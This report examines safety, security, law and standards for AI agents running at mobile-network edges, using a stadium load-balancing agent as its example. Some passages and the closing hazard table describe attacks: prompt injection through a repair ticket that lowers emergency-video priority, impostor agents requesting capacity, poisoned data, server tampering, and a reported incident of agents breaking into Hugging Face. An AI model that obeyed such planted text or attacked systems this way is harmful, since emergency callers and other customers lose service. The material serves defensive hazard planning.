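# Safety and Security Standards for AI Agents at the Network Edge

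## What an AI agent at the network edge is, and how it differs from conventional AI

An AI agent at the network edge is software that runs close to a mobile network's users, receives a goal from the network operator, and chooses some of the steps to achieve it. The goal might be to keep emergency video working during a football match, or to find out why a cluster of base stations keeps dropping calls. Operators have long automated such work with fixed rules, and more recently with statistical models that predict load or flag faults. Nobody writes down all of an agent's possible actions beforehand, so an operator cannot decide whether to let it go live just by checking a list of them.

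### How a mobile network is laid out

A phone connects to the network by radio through a base station. The base stations and their supporting equipment form the radio access network (RAN). Cables and microwave links connect the RAN to the core network, which checks who a subscriber is, tracks the phone's location and passes its traffic to the internet or to another phone. Management systems collect alarms and measurements, change settings and open repair tickets, but carry no customer traffic. Most network engineers spend their day using these systems.

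Much of a network's core and most of its management systems run in a few central data centres. The network edge is the computing and control that an operator places nearer to users, at base stations, in local exchanges, or on a customer's premises, such as a factory or a hospital. Operators do this because shorter distances reduce delay and because some customers want their data to stay on site. The boundary is a matter of degree, since a regional exchange is at the edge relative to the core but fairly central relative to a base station.

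O-RAN, a family of open specifications for the RAN, adds a platform for control software called the RAN intelligent controller (RIC). The non-real-time RIC sits in the management layer and runs applications called rApps. The near-real-time RIC is faster and runs xApps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales*, describe how a request passes through both. An operator states what it wants in ordinary language. An rApp turns the request into a policy and sends it to the near-real-time RIC over the A1 interface. An xApp then carries out the policy by sending commands to the base station over the E2 interface, and the base station sends measurements back. The near-real-time RIC must be fairly close to its base stations to meet its deadlines, which makes it well suited to hosting control software at the edge. Parts of this design are already in commercial use,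 and the American operator Verizon plans to deploy Ericsson's controller for rApps nationwide this year, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026).

### Three speeds of control

The time available for a decision limits what kind of software can make it. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on language-driven network control by largely the same Sydney group, puts the boundaries of the near-real-time loop at about 10 milliseconds (ms) and 1 second. The survey *Large Language Model-based Optimization for Wireless Communication* (2026) gives typical tasks for each range. In the table below, a network slice is a logically separate part of the network reserved for one kind of service.

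| Time per cycle | Where the control runs | Typical work | Can a language model serve it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 ms | Inside the base station, outside both RICs | Scheduling, beam tracking, fast power control | No |
| 10 ms to 1 s | Near-real-time RIC (xApps) | Steering traffic between cells, controlling slices | Some fast models, for single short decisions |
| Above 1 s | Non-real-time RIC (rApps) and management systems | Interpreting requests, setting policy, planning | Yes, if the deadline allows several seconds |

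The last column is based on a small number of measurements. Li and colleagues gave plain-language requests to seven programs and timed how long each took to return a policy. Two of the cloud-hosted language models, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, met the 1-second limit on 17.9% and 0% of calls, respectively. Jev-1.13.0, a decision model that selects from listed options instead of writing an answer piece by piece, met it on 99.8% of calls. Sending the policy over A1 and E2 took less than 25 ms, so nearly all the delay came from the model.

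Those are times for one call, and an agent usually makes several. The same paper cites MX-AI, a system that connects language-model agents to a real base station, whose round trips take 1 to 12 seconds. Queues add to the wait. At two requests a second, one request in twenty to Qwen3.8-Flash waited more than 20 seconds before the model started processing it.

Running the model on site avoids the trip to the cloud but somewhat reduces quality. *From Description to Detection* (2025) tested four local models on detecting an attack that locks users out of the network. DeepSeek-R1 took 6.7 seconds on average. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looked feasible within the time limit, while the Mistral and Phi models answered much faster but raised many false alarms. These models are now more than a year old. Newer ones on better hardware will do better, but it is unclear how much better at a real base station.

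Claims of speed deserve some suspicion. Of the 139 groups of papers in the *SoK* review, 50 claimed that their system fitted a control loop or time budget, but the review found matching measurements for only four. An operator considering an agent for the near-real-time RIC should ask for timings of the whole path from measurement to effect, taken under realistic load and on the hardware the agent will run on, and should look at the slowest cases as well as the average.

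Most designs keep the language model out of the fast control loop. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) recommends that the model plan over seconds to minutes while lightweight controllers react within milliseconds. In *xAppGen* (2026), a language model writes the xApp beforehand, and the finished program runs within the sub-second limit. Keeping the model out of the fast loop may sacrifice little performance. In a simulation of 21 cells, Li and colleagues let the model set priorities directly every second and found no clear improvement over an ordinary numerical xApp that followed the model's policy. Direct control made service measurably worse in 5 of 28 comparisons.

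### One stadium, handled three ways

NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a framework from an alliance of mobile operators, defines an AI agent as an "autonomous or semi-autonomous software entity" that perceives inputs such as measurements or requests, reasons, makes decisions and acts to achieve defined objectives. The same glossary defines agentic AI more broadly as AI systems that plan, collaborate and carry out tasks, often with other agents, under intents, policies and guardrails that people define. An intent specifies the result the operator wants, such as a delay of no more than 15 ms, but not the steps to achieve it.

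Suppose, then, that the cells around a stadium fill up during a match.

A fixed rule might move some users to a neighbouring cell if a cell's load stays above 80% for five minutes. An engineer wrote the rule, and a tester can try every outcome it allows. The rule also moves users when the neighbouring cell is full, because it doesn't check that cell's load.

A forecasting model trained on earlier matches predicts at kick-off that load will reach 95% by half-time, which gives the operator time to prepare. But the model only outputs a number, and a person or a script still determines the response. If a script responds, a bad forecast can trigger only the actions written into it.

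An agent receives an intent to keep the emergency services' video working in the stadium until the match ends. It reads the load figures, looks up the match schedule and finds that a nearby cell is in sleep mode to save energy. It tries two remedies in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. It then asks the agent in charge of energy use to wake the cell, and sends a policy that gives emergency video priority. It checks the result a minute later and restores the old settings after the final whistle, though it may take different steps at the next match.

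Conventional AI in networks can monitor and predict but typically cannot run multi-step loops across several parts of the network, according to *Agentic AI and Agentic Networking for Next-Generation Computer Networks* (2026), a workshop outline from the European conference EuCNC.

A language model only produces text. The rest of the agent is a control loop, which NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* calls a harness. It takes in the intent, manages memory, selects tools and hands work over when necessary. An assessor needs to know which part does what, because ordinary code follows its rules consistently and a language model may not. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the United Nations' telecoms agency, ITU, advises developers to use the model for work that needs judgement and code for whatever must follow a fixed rule. Authorisation tokens and other secrets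 can then pass between agents without going through the model.

Because the agent composes its own actions, an answer can be correctly formatted and still be wrong. It can exceed a quota that several services share, as Li and colleagues point out in *SoK*, or rest on measurements that contradict one another. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If each of ten steps were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be right only about 82% of the time. In practice, steps build on earlier ones, so a misreading at the start tends to carry through to the end.

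Memory makes an agent's behaviour depend on its past. An agent may keep avoiding a cell because it recorded last month that the cell was under repair. Memory also changes after testing, so an agent that passed its tests in March may by June hold notes that no tester has seen. Agents can also delegate parts of a task to other agents. In NGMN's example of fault repair, one agent receives a customer's complaint and passes the radio part to a second agent, which passes some of that work to a sub-agent. NGMN holds the operator accountable for everything that any of these agents initiates.

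An agent's language model receives its instructions and data in the same stream of text, so a line that somebody typed into a repair ticket can work as a command and give the agent a different task. Engineers call this prompt injection. It has no counterpart in forecasting models, where strange input just produces a strange number.

### What the edge adds

All of that applies equally to an agent in a central data centre. The edge adds other difficulties, mostly because of where the equipment is located.

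Edge equipment sits in street cabinets, on rooftops and in customers' back rooms, where someone with basic tools may be able to reach the machine, its ports and the storage that holds the model and its passwords. Power, cooling and space are also scarce, so the model has to be small. Smaller or compressed models answer faster but lose accuracy, according to *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks*. The agent at the base station may therefore be much weaker than the one buyers saw demonstrated.

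If a digger cuts the cable to the control centre, or a storm takes down the microwave link, the agent runs without a supervisor or new policies, and perhaps with nowhere to send its logs. Local control may well be most useful during these outages. Even when the link works, the agent may have to act in under a second. That leaves little time for a human in the loop, who must approve an action before it happens, or a human on the loop, who watches and steps in only when needed. People then have to set the limits in advance and review the results afterwards.

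The equipment an edge agent depends on often has several owners. At a stadium, for example, a tower company may own the mast, two operators the radios on it, a cloud provider the server, and the stadium the ground underneath. Each may have the right to enter, update or switch off something the agent needs. Before the agent goes live, somebody has to establish who may stop it and who can read its records.

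Operators also have good reasons to install the same model everywhere, but rare errors then become frequent across the network. If the model makes one decision a second and errs once in a million decisions, a single site has an error every eleven or twelve days, but 10,000 sites together have one every 100 seconds. Errors are more serious when they are not independent. An input that causes an error in one copy, such as a faulty update to a shared data feed, will probably cause errors in the others within the same minute, and neighbouring cells then cannot cover for one another.

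### The operator's agents and the customers' agents

Some agents at the edge do not help run the network. For example, a factory may rent space on an operator's edge server for an agent that directs its warehouse robots. EuCNC's workshop outline distinguishes agents for the network from a network for agents. The operator is responsible for what its own agents do to the network. It supplies the factory's agent with computing power and a connection, and must keep that agent away from the network's controls and other customers' systems.

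The separation becomes harder to maintain once customers' agents start to make requests. TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports that Nik Willetts, head of the industry association TM Forum, believes customers may expect to deal with operators through AI agents within 18 months. He also expects business customers to want their agents to order services and adjust capacity. Such a request may reach the operator's own agent as text. Li and colleagues offer a usable test of where the boundary lies. In their stadium setting, a policy is unsafe if it touches another customer's traffic or gives a customer critical priority that the customer is not entitled to.

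### Levels of autonomy

TM Forum grades autonomy from 0 to 5. The level names below come from its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024). The division of labour for levels 0 to 4 comes from a specification by 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks. iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* reproduces that specification. The description of level 5 comes from Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026). "Awareness" means gathering information about what is happening in the network.

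| Level | TM Forum's name | System alone | People and system | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operations and maintenance | None | None | All five tasks |
| 1 | Assisted operations and maintenance | None | Execution, awareness | Analysis, decision, intent |
| 2 | Partial autonomous network | Execution | Awareness, analysis | Decision, intent |
| 3 | Conditional autonomous network | Execution, awareness | Analysis, decision | Intent |
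| 4 | Highly autonomous network | Execution, awareness, analysis, decision | Intent | None |
| 5 | Fully autonomous network | All five tasks | None | None |

NGMN wrote in August 2026 that most operators work at Level 2 or 3 and hope to reach Level 4 over the next few years. Claims to have already reached Level 4 need close reading because TM Forum validates a specific job in one part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN, according to Telecoms Tech News. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026) reports that the Malaysian operator DNB gained Level 4 for three of five categories of radio fault. DNB says those three make up 98% of daily incidents. By November 2026 TM Forum had issued 53 Level 4 certifications to 20 operators, 87% of them in Asia, according to TelecomTV. Yet only 21% of respondents to a TM Forum survey worked at Level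 3 or above overall.

Agents in today's networks mostly analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, and TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* describes action without human intervention as a longer-term ambition. One exception is a system from the Australian operator NBN Co and Ericsson, which obtained a Level 4 validation for predicting and repairing the effects of a weather condition on fixed wireless service. Ericsson says the system works without people in the standard flow and can reverse its own changes. A level describes who does the work, not how safely it is done, so a Level 4 system can still be poorly secured.

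### How agents reach tools and one another

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools. A program called an MCP server offers a list of operations, each with a name, a written description and the inputs it needs. The agent's software reads the list, the model picks an operation, and the server carries it out and returns the result. At the stadium, one server might offer load measurements and another access to the digital twin. NGMN expects operators to offer agents their existing RAN controllers as tools of limited scope, either through MCP or through older interfaces. The agent then requests a change, and the controller, which has a long record in the network, makes it.

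The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes an Agent Card that states its role and skills. Another agent can read the card, send a task, and receive progress reports and a result. The stadium agent would use A2A to find the energy agent and send it the task of waking the sleeping cell.

A telecoms extension of A2A, called A2A-T, is under development. NGMN considers the work promising but warns that another variant of A2A might be controversial. It still sees no widely adopted, telecom-ready protocol in which agents from different vendors use the same terms to mean the same things. MCP and A2A carry messages without checking whether a request is wise, so the operator has to add those checks.

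### Safety and security

A system is safe if it does not cause harm through its own mistakes or failures around it, and secure if it withstands people who try to misuse it. Suppose the stadium agent takes capacity away from emergency video. This is a safety failure if the agent relied on measurements that were ten minutes old, and a security failure if someone planted a sentence in a repair ticket that led it to do so. The ambulance crew loses its video in both cases, but the remedies differ. Fresher data and broader tests help prevent the accident, but they do much less against an attacker who looks for what the tests missed.

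Safety and security measures can also undermine each other. Disconnecting an agent that behaves suspiciously is sound security practice, but if that agent was balancing the network load at a full stadium, disconnecting it may interrupt emergency calls. The safe state of a telecom network, meaning the condition it should enter when something fails, is therefore usually reduced service rather than shutdown.

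## Finding out which standards and laws apply

An operator that runs an AI agent in a mobile network may have to comply with laws, standards and contracts. A regulator can fine an operator for breaking a law, but a standard usually binds only those who have promised to follow it. An operator should therefore start with AI law, then check telecom and product security law, and finish with voluntary standards and contracts. Most of the law that applies to network agents today is telecom security law, which was not written for agents.

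The EU AI Act classifies a system mainly by what its provider intends it to do, so an operator in an EU country has to check each agent separately. For example, an operator might run an edge site inside a factory, where its agent balances load between the surrounding cells and the factory's own agent, on the same server, directs warehouse robots. Elsewhere, the operator might use agents to sort repair tickets, detect intruders on its systems and control fire alarms at its larger edge sites.

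### High-risk status under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14). Most network agents are probably not high-risk, although people often describe them as "likely high-risk" because telecom networks are critical infrastructure.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and its point 2 covers AI systems meant to serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent on a critical network is therefore high-risk under this point only if it is meant to serve as a safety component. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, explains that the failure of such a component may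 endanger many people's lives and health. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply a narrower test. An agent counts only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and so prevents injury or damage to property. It might do this by detecting a dangerous condition, triggering a safe stop, or supervising another system that does either. Systems that only inform, organise or optimise do not count, nor do systems used solely for cybersecurity.

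The draft also limits the category to agents meant for organisations that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Public mobile networks are among the services that can qualify. An operator with this status need not reveal it to suppliers and can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules in the purchase contract. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the result a "narrow gateway".

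| Agent | High-risk under Annex III, point 2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts repair tickets or predicts load | No | The draft guidelines give both as examples outside the category |
| Balances load between cells | Probably not | It optimises the network |
| Watches only for intruders | No | Cybersecurity alone is not a safety function |
| Controls fire alarms at an edge data centre | Yes, if the operator is a critical entity | The draft gives the same example for cloud computing centres |
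| Gives emergency services' video priority | Unsettled | Failure could endanger people, but the agent does not protect the infrastructure itself |

The last case is difficult because of an amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 6 AI Act Classification rules for high-risk AI systems* gives the new wording. Under paragraph 1a, a system used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as performance optimisation, is not a safety component. Paragraph 1b overrides this for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that can take network capacity from an ambulance crew arguably falls under paragraph 1b. The Commission's draft, published two months before the amendment took effect, suggests that such an agent is not a safety component.

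The European Commission's examples from other sectors do not resolve the question. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page classes a traffic-light system that gives some road users priority as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. The page does not class a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid as high-risk, because the Commission finds no direct link to harm, even though a bad forecast could affect the supply.

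An operator would have a better case for exclusion if a separate mechanism, which the agent could not change, reserved capacity for emergency services. Under the draft guidelines, assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. Without such a mechanism, it is safer to treat the agent as high-risk. Annex III separately lists AI that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching first responders, but an agent that only prioritises radio traffic does neither.

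Under the draft guidelines, operators cannot avoid high-risk status by adding a human approver, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose. Human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status. Splitting the work among several agents does not avoid that status either, because the guidelines treat linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system. If the ticket agent could also switch off the fire alarms through another agent, the operator would have to assess both agents together. A genuinely separable function can still fall outside the high-risk classification.

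Article 6(3) offers a limited exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment. The provider must document its reasoning before the system goes into service and must also register the system. An agent that was never a safety component needs no exemption, but the operator should still keep a short written explanation because the agent's tools and purpose may change.

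The Commission's guidelines will not be binding, even in their final form. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation, but the firm expects national authorities to follow the Commission. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission had not adopted the final version by 20 November 2026.

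### The factory's agent and the product rules

The factory's robot agent may also be high-risk as part of a regulated product. This applies if the AI is either a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists laws on radio equipment and machinery among those in Annex I.

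An agent is unlikely to qualify as a safety component of a machine if it only decides which shelf a robot visits next, but it may well qualify if it also decides when the robot must stop for a person. The German guide predates the 2026 amendment, so the factory should check with the robot's manufacturer how the law now treats machinery.

Under the amendment, outside assessment of radio equipment no longer counts in deciding whether an AI system is high-risk if the law requires that assessment solely because of risks other than health and safety, such as interference or the distribution of radio spectrum. A base station that needs assessment only for those reasons does not make the agent inside it high-risk.

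### When the AI Act's duties begin

The high-risk duties apply from **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review reports that the Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026. The 2027 and 2028 dates are fixed, and Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another extension if standards arrive late.

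A system already in service when its date arrives comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Launching early offers little protection for an agent whose operator regularly replaces the model or adds tools. Either step could count as a significant change, and the operator would then have to bring a running system into compliance.

Some parts of the Act apply now, whatever the agent's risk class. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, which matters if the operator's agent answers questions from the factory's staff. Providers and deployers must also take steps to help their staff understand AI, though the amended Act does not require any particular level of knowledge.

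Companies preparing for 2027 still lack most of the standards meant to help them comply. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists one such standard so far, on quality management for AI providers. European standards bodies are still writing the others after missing deadlines in April and August 2025.

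### Telecom and product security law

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which member states put into effect through national laws, already applies to operators of public mobile networks of any size. It has no separate rules for AI agents, but an agent that changes radio settings is part of the operator's information systems, like any other software. The operator therefore has to control access to the agent, manage supplier risks, plan for outages and handle incidents. Senior management has to approve and oversee these measures.

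NIS2 also requires an operator that learns of a significant incident to give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month of that notification. If the load-balancing agent misreads its data and cuts off service across a city, the operator may have to report the outage even though no attack took place. The operator therefore needs to find out quickly whether an agent caused an outage.

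The factory may have its own NIS2 duties, depending on its size and what it makes. Both companies could then have to report the same incident at the shared site, so they should agree beforehand how to exchange logs. National telecom law adds duties to keep emergency calls available, which may restrict an agent more tightly than the AI Act does.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and most of its duties fall on manufacturers. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The main requirements, including secure design and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. They would cover a vendor that sells the operator an agent or the server it runs on. An operator that writes an agent only for its own network is probably not a manufacturer, but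 it may become one if it sells a copy to the factory.

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute like the EU's, but its Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires operators to identify and reduce the risk of "security compromises", a term broad enough to include failures that affect a network's availability or performance. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and takes a detailed government code of practice into account.

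The United States has no federal law that classifies AI systems by risk in this way. Federal Communications Commission rules on outage reporting and emergency calls apply whether a person or an agent caused the problem. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it compulsory. States also have their own AI laws, so a national operator has to check the laws in each state where it works.

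### Standards and contracts

The title of a technical document can make a study look like a rule. A specification or standard contains requirements that a tester can check, while a technical report, white paper or guide usually collects risks and advice. ETSI documents mark requirements with the word "shall". ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (TR 104 051, 2025) defines how to read "should" and "may" but not "shall", so a vendor cannot meaningfully claim to conform to it. An operator can still use the report as a checklist of attacks, such as poisoned training data and prompt injection.

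The table below covers the main work in late 2026. The entries on 6G, ZSM, TM Forum, the IETF and GSMA follow NGMN's August 2026 review. "By contract" means that a document binds only the vendors and operators that have agreed to follow it, unless a law also adopts it.

| Body | Document or work | Status | Does it bind? | Agents and the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP | TS 28.105, managing AI and machine learning | Published and periodically revised | By contract | Covers machine-learning models in networks; no specific rules for language-model agents or the edge |
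| 3GPP | 6G studies, including TR 22.870 and TR 32.801-01 | In progress; the second was at draft 0.3.0 in June 2026 | No | Explore agentic AI in network management |
| O-RAN Alliance, Working Group 11 | Security specifications for O-RAN | Published and periodically revised | By contract | Cover RICs, xApps and rApps, including those at the edge, but mainly as software |
| ETSI | TR 104 051, AI security in telecoms | Published June 2025 | No | Covers telecom uses of AI in general |
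| ETSI | EN 304 223, baseline security for AI | Published European Standard | By contract | Covers AI systems in general |
| ETSI ZSM | Architecture for automated network management | Published, with work continuing | By contract | Covers control loops across domains; does not prescribe how agents should interact |
| ETSI MEC | Specifications for edge computing platforms | Published, with work continuing | By contract | Cover the edge; written for applications in general |
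| TM Forum | GB1087 and IG1463 on agent security; IG1453 on A2A-T | Published guides | By contract | Cover agents in telecom networks; not specific to the edge |
| ITU-T Study Group 17 | Standards for AI security and agent identity | In progress | No | Address agents in general |
| IETF | Drafts on agent communication, discovery and identity | Early; may lead to a new working group | No | Address agents in general |
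| GSMA | White paper on agents and their protocols | Published early 2026 | No | Lists requirements for telecom agents |
| NIST | AI Risk Management Framework; AI Agent Standards Initiative | Framework published 2023; initiative began 2026 | No | The framework covers AI in general; the initiative covers agents |

None of these documents appears to set binding requirements specifically for AI agents at the edge. The operator in the example would have to combine several, and could use O-RAN's specifications for the controller, ETSI's baseline for the AI system and MEC for the edge platform. Following the security baseline does not yet give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the only harmonised standard so far covers quality management.

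The combination of standards binds a vendor only if the operator writes it into the contract. A clause such as "complies with relevant ETSI standards" is too vague to enforce. A useful clause specifies the document, version and sections, and the evidence the vendor must supply. It should also require the vendor to report changes to the model, since an update could make the earlier evidence out of date.

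For high-risk agents, the amended Article 25 of the AI Act requires written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and components, according to Legal 500. It also specifies what information, technical access and help an original provider must give to a company that takes over its role. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. An operator that turns a vendor's general-purpose agent into a fire-control system could become the provider, so it should secure the vendor's help beforehand.

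### What operators find missing

In August 2026, NGMN listed twelve gaps in the standards for agentic AI. It cautioned that its review was not exhaustive and that other bodies might already have closed some of them. NGMN emphasizes common interfaces, as expected of a group that speaks for mobile operators, who benefit when products from different vendors are interchangeable. Its security concerns have support elsewhere, since NGMN reports that TM Forum's own guide to agent security acknowledges the problem.

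The gaps in standards that matter most when deciding whether to deploy an agent are in security and supervision. NGMN found no standard framework for managing an agent's identity, permissions and safe operation across different parts of a network. Existing frameworks also give little guidance on how engineers should receive warnings from an agent, check its decisions or override it while it runs. Operators may therefore invent incompatible procedures, and an engineer who moves between teams may not know how to stop an unfamiliar agent.

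The industry also lacks detailed rules for how operators admit and test an agent, when they may give it more responsibility, and how they check it after an update. Without such rules, a vendor and an operator can both call an agent "certified" and mean different things.

Besides the missing common protocol, several other gaps make it harder for agents to work together. Agents have no standard way to share knowledge of the current situation, so the energy agent at the factory might treat a cell as idle while the load agent is preparing to use it. Information models from 3GPP and TM Forum can differ in naming and scope. NGMN also wants a vendor-neutral layer that would translate each manufacturer's alarms and settings into one form.

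The remaining gaps concern organisation, scale and cost. NGMN found little guidance on:

- coordinating the work of different standards bodies;
- dividing work among agents in a large network;
- deciding how many agents a task needs;
- letting network experts build agents without much programming;
- preparing staff and controlling spending on language models.

The last item can affect safety. A company can tell an employee to stop using a chatbot when the monthly budget runs out, but cutting off an agent that maintains a live service may disrupt that service. NGMN's project leads make this point in *NGMN*, a Fierce Network interview about the review.

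None of the twelve gaps is specific to the edge. NGMN's proposals would help with identity and supervision anywhere in the network, but they don't specify what an agent should do when its cable is cut or someone opens its cabinet. For now, the operator and the factory have to decide this themselves.

### ITU's work on agent identity

ITU-T Study Group 17, which writes the ITU's security standards, has taken up part of this work. Its chair, Arnaud Taddei, says in ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs* that the industry has "absolutely no model" for securing agentic AI in an interoperable way. Today's protections are separate products from individual providers. In 2026 the group was setting up a working group on AI security, called Question 16/17. It also scheduled a workshop on digital identities for March and one on managing trust for June.

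In July, ITU (2026) announced a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. ITU wants the group to preserve human control over tasks such as operating critical infrastructure. The planned work includes common definitions, designs for identity and agent discovery, and benchmarks for assessing agents continuously. The group will also draw up a roadmap to coordinate standards bodies. It planned to meet first in Paris in November 2026 and then in Geneva in January 2027.

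An operator going live this winter should not wait for the focus group's results. Focus groups do not issue standards. This one reports to Study Group 17, which would still have to turn its proposals into a formal ITU Recommendation. The Recommendation would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

Another Study Group 17 workshop may be useful sooner. According to ITU's programme, one of the workshop's starting points is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. One session covers the security evidence that companies building agents into larger systems should require from suppliers of agents, tools and models. The operator in the example needs a list of such evidence for its contract, whether or not ITU later makes the list a standard.

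### One standard or several

Taddei compares the scale of the task to the work on the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, which gave network engineers a common description of how computers communicate. Without a common standard for agents, if the factory's load agent and energy agent came from different vendors and described permissions differently, the operator would need software to translate between them. A translation mistake could turn "may recommend" into "may change". A single standard would also let testers check one set of rules and reuse the results at other sites.

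NGMN sees a risk that standards bodies are duplicating work. A2A, A2A-T (TM Forum's telecom version of A2A) and AGNTCY (a Linux Foundation project) may each be defining separate ways to describe an agent's skills, find other agents and translate intents. A vendor that supports all of them has more code to secure, but if it supports only one, its customers may find it hard to change supplier.

One argument for several standards is that agents do different kinds of work. An xApp may have less than a second to act, while an agent negotiating a factory's capacity order can take minutes. They need different limits on message size, delay and human approval. A single standard for both would take years to agree on and might have to be vague where edge systems need precision.

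Specialised standards can also fit together. NGMN notes that A2A-T uses the extension mechanism built into A2A, so telecom companies can add what they need without replacing the base protocol. Groups working on different layers are already coordinating to some extent. ITU's *AI-Enabled Network Evolution* (2026) describes a joint workshop in June 2026 where ITU's group on future networks and ETSI's group on telecom cloud software discussed cooperation.

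Operators need a common standard less between their networks than within them. NGMN's project leads told Fierce Network that they do not expect agents to break roaming, because networks will still exchange calls and data through existing 3GPP interfaces. They expect more trouble with repairs. If a call crosses two networks and only one can fix faults automatically, the customer may have to wait for the slower one. Network slices that span several operators could have similar problems, and the project leads want more study of these cases.

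The history of OSI supports a compromise. Engineers still use its model as a shared vocabulary, but the internet runs mainly on TCP/IP, a different family of protocols. For agents, a small common core covering identity, permissions, stop commands and log records would probably bring most of the safety benefit. Specialised standards could then set the timing and other technical limits for each kind of control. Until that core exists, the operator should specify in each contract which protocol and version its agents use, and test any translation between protocols or versions before the agents relying on it can change the network.

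## Identifying what can go wrong

An operator has to write its own hazard list for each edge deployment. Published lists describe the general risks of AI in telecoms, so they can't cover the specific alarms, tickets and controls that a particular agent can reach. A hazard here means any way the agent could contribute to harm, whether by accident or through an attack. Each list should cover one agent at one site, because a list for "our network agents" tends to be too vague to test against.

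Suppose the stadium agent runs on a server in an equipment room under the stands. It balances load between the cells around the stadium and keeps the emergency services' video working during matches.

### What the agent can reach

The first step is to write down everything the agent reads. NGMN gives a starting inventory: measurements, alarms, tickets, intents, policies, maps of how equipment connects, configuration settings and records of past operations. The stadium agent also reads the match schedule and its own notes from earlier matches. Reference documents belong on the list too. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN research, describes a system that looks up O-RAN documentation and internal knowledge and adds what it finds to the agents' prompts. An out-of-date manual can mislead such an agent as easily as a faulty sensor can.

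Listing what the agent can change is harder because much of its influence is indirect. In one design from the same survey, the language model cannot send commands to the radio network. It produces a request, two rApps process the validated version, and three xApps carry out the control loop. An assessor who checked only the model's permissions would find no access to a base station, but a poor request could still change how the base station allocates capacity. The operator should therefore trace each permitted request through the chain and record the last setting it can affect.

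The same reasoning applies to the tools and agents that the stadium agent can call. The stadium agent cannot switch cells on or off, but it can call the energy agent, which can. The hazard list should therefore include a cell being switched off during a match.

Next comes the question of who can influence what the agent reads. At the stadium this includes:

- customers and contractors who write repair tickets;
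- the event organiser, who supplies the schedule;
- vendors that provide data feeds, tools and model updates;
- anyone who can enter the equipment room;
- the crowd, since thousands of phones shape the load figures.

Most of these people mean no harm. An organiser who forgets to announce extra time can mislead the agent without attacking anything.

The people harmed may have no contract with the operator. If the agent gives too much capacity to the stadium, residents in the next street may be unable to make calls, and visitors roaming from foreign networks could lose service. The list should name these groups, along with ambulance crews and anyone who needs to call for help, because an operator that counts only its own customers' complaints will miss some of the harm.

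### A hazard table for the stadium

The table below turns those lists into specific hazards. The times are rough estimates for this example, and an operator should replace them with times measured in drills at its own site.

| Cause | Effect | Who notices first | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent mistakes a failing cable for a crowd surge | It moves users to cells that depend on the same cable, and more calls drop | Engineers, if they see the cable alarm | Minutes |
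| The agent invents a command or gives a wrong value | The controller rejects it, or a valid but wrong setting takes effect | The controller, or else users | Under a second, or hours |
| The agent protects video by squeezing ordinary calls | Spectators cannot reach emergency services | Callers | During the match, but the operator may learn of it later |
| The agent keeps starting and stopping equipment | Connections break repeatedly | An engineer who looks at the trend | Ten minutes or more |
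| Every site receives the same faulty update | Neighbouring cells fail together | The control centre | Minutes |
| Someone hides an instruction in a ticket | The agent lowers the priority of emergency video | The ambulance crew | At the next emergency |
| An impostor agent requests capacity | Another customer loses service | That customer | Hours |
| Someone tampers with the server | The attacker can alter the agent or steal its passwords | Possibly nobody | Days or longer |

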